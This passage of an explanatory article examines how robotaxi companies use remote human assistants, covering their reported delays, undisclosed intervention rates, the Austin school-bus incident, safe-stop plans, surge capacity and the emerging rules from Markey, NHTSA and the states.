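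When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an available agent certified for that type of request and continues to make its own decisions while it waits. The agent might report what a camera shows or draw a path around an obstacle. The car then checks the answer against its sensor data and may use, delay or reject it. According to Waymo's letter, the average wait is "a matter of seconds", and the car resolves most of its questions before the agent replies.

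Only Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars in service. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. That would help in a case like the blocked left turn. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10.

The speed limit makes delay less dangerous, and it is slightly below the 20 km/h that *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* considers safe for its own system.

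The line between advice and driving is less clear than most of the letters suggest. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, to get it onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo does not call this remote driving and has used it only in training. But the agent starts a movement that the car's software had not initiated, much as a Tesla operator would.

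#### How much the delay matters

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on March 31, 2026, combines the letters with the companies' later answers.

| Company | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from centres abroad (medians) |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to staff, 80 in the other direction |
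| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

Markey treats the differences as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. He also criticises Waymo for placing about half its agents in the Philippines, where the delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, since its two US centres have the same delay even though they are more than 1,000 miles apart.

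The extra tenth of a second matters little for advice, because the agent needs seconds to look at the scene and answer. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres in that tenth of a second, but 67 metres in the five seconds an agent might take to answer. The car's own check therefore has to provide most of the protection against outdated advice.

#### How often staff intervene

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and May Mobility added that companies measure it too differently for a fair comparison. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of the car's performance, because the car often sends one for confirmation when it could proceed without an answer. Markey argued that frequent help would undermine the claim that these vehicles drive themselves.

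Waymo's other figures can't settle the question. It has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, and provides about 400,000 paid trips a week. If each request took an agent 30 seconds and the agents were always busy, they could answer

70 × 168 hours × 120 requests an hour ≈ 1.4 million requests a week

or about three and a half for every trip. If they were busy only 5 percent of the time, they would answer one request for every six trips. Both are compatible with what Waymo has published.

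Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. The drop suggests that its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't show that the total number of remote interactions fell.

Markey and the companies are partly arguing about different things. A car could request help often and still be safe if it waited safely for every answer. But without knowing how many requests the cars make, nobody outside the companies can calculate how often staff answer wrongly.

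### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo was approaching from the other direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

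The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and he considers this case a reason for doubt. The case does show a gap in that safeguard. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but this car sent the agent a question that its software had not resolved, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent was supposed to be a backup but in effect made that decision alone.

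Markey also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driver's licence contributed. The NTSB's account makes both unlikely as the main explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms were still extended when the car moved off. Even a slightly delayed picture would have shown them.

A better rule would take into account that a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" would make the car wait for no reason. The car was already stopped, so Waymo could require two agents to agree before the car passed a possible school bus. Two agents looking at the same unclear picture could still make the same mistake, but the second check would take only a few seconds.

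Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. The NTSB later began investigating another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

### Stopping without human help

A robotaxi with no driver needs a way to end a ride safely when something fails. Its safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, is usually a stop out of the way of traffic. An automatic trip on the X-62A gives control to a pilot, but the robotaxi's software must reach the safe state without a driver.

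If the data link fails, the companies rely on their vehicles to reach or stay in a safe place without remote help. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Motional's cars would move to a safe position or stay in one, and the company can send someone to help if its remote staff can't solve the problem.

Markey sees these plans as an admission that the vehicles depend on remote staff, while the companies see them as evidence of independence because the car reaches safety alone. The plans are consistent with a more limited conclusion, that a car may be able to stop safely without help but still need help to continue. Markey's stronger objection is that they rely on the car always being able to get off the road. Waymo has a 2-mile-an-hour tool because a car might stop in a traffic lane beside the shoulder.

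Staying in place can also be the right choice at first. After a Waymo hit a schoolgirl in Santa Monica, California, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The girl had walked to the side of the road by herself. If the car had moved before someone checked that nobody was under or beside it, it could have caused a worse injury.

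### When many cars need help at once

A shared remote station works well only if most cars don't need it at the same time. Suppose 1,000 Waymos asked for help together and each request took 30 seconds. The 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car would wait about seven minutes. The wait could be longer if only some agents held the right certificate.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a surge of this kind. Waymo's cars were still working and could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation. Waymo said afterwards that the requests had created a backlog and that the delays had added to congestion.

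Waymo has four remote centres and automatically moves work to another if one fails. This protects against a fire or a network fault at one site, but it adds no capacity when the whole fleet calls at once. The measures described in Zoox's letter also address demand. The company monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet works if the surge builds slowly. If the surge is sudden, the cars are already on the road, so they must be able to wait somewhere safe or manage without an answer from staff.

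### Rules for remote staff

Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance when he published his report. Companies therefore decide for themselves how many cars each remote assistant may serve and how much delay is acceptable. They must still report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Zoox's federal exemption for its purpose-built robotaxi expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

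Some states have gone further. California requires training for remote staff, and Nuro says the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires companies to show that their driverless vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition, and to provide safety data and a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The state can withdraw permission from an unsafe operator.

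A consortium of vehicle companies published recommendations on remote assistance in 2023, covering training and the difference between advising and driving. In 2025, Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme's training and daily operations against them. Wrong answers like the one in Austin can still occur in a programme that follows the recommendations.

Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is working on a bill that would regulate staff qualifications, delay, overseas centres and reporting, according to TechSpot. Requiring companies to report the numbers of requests and wrong answers would best show how well remote assistance works as a backup. A US licence requirement alone would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin.
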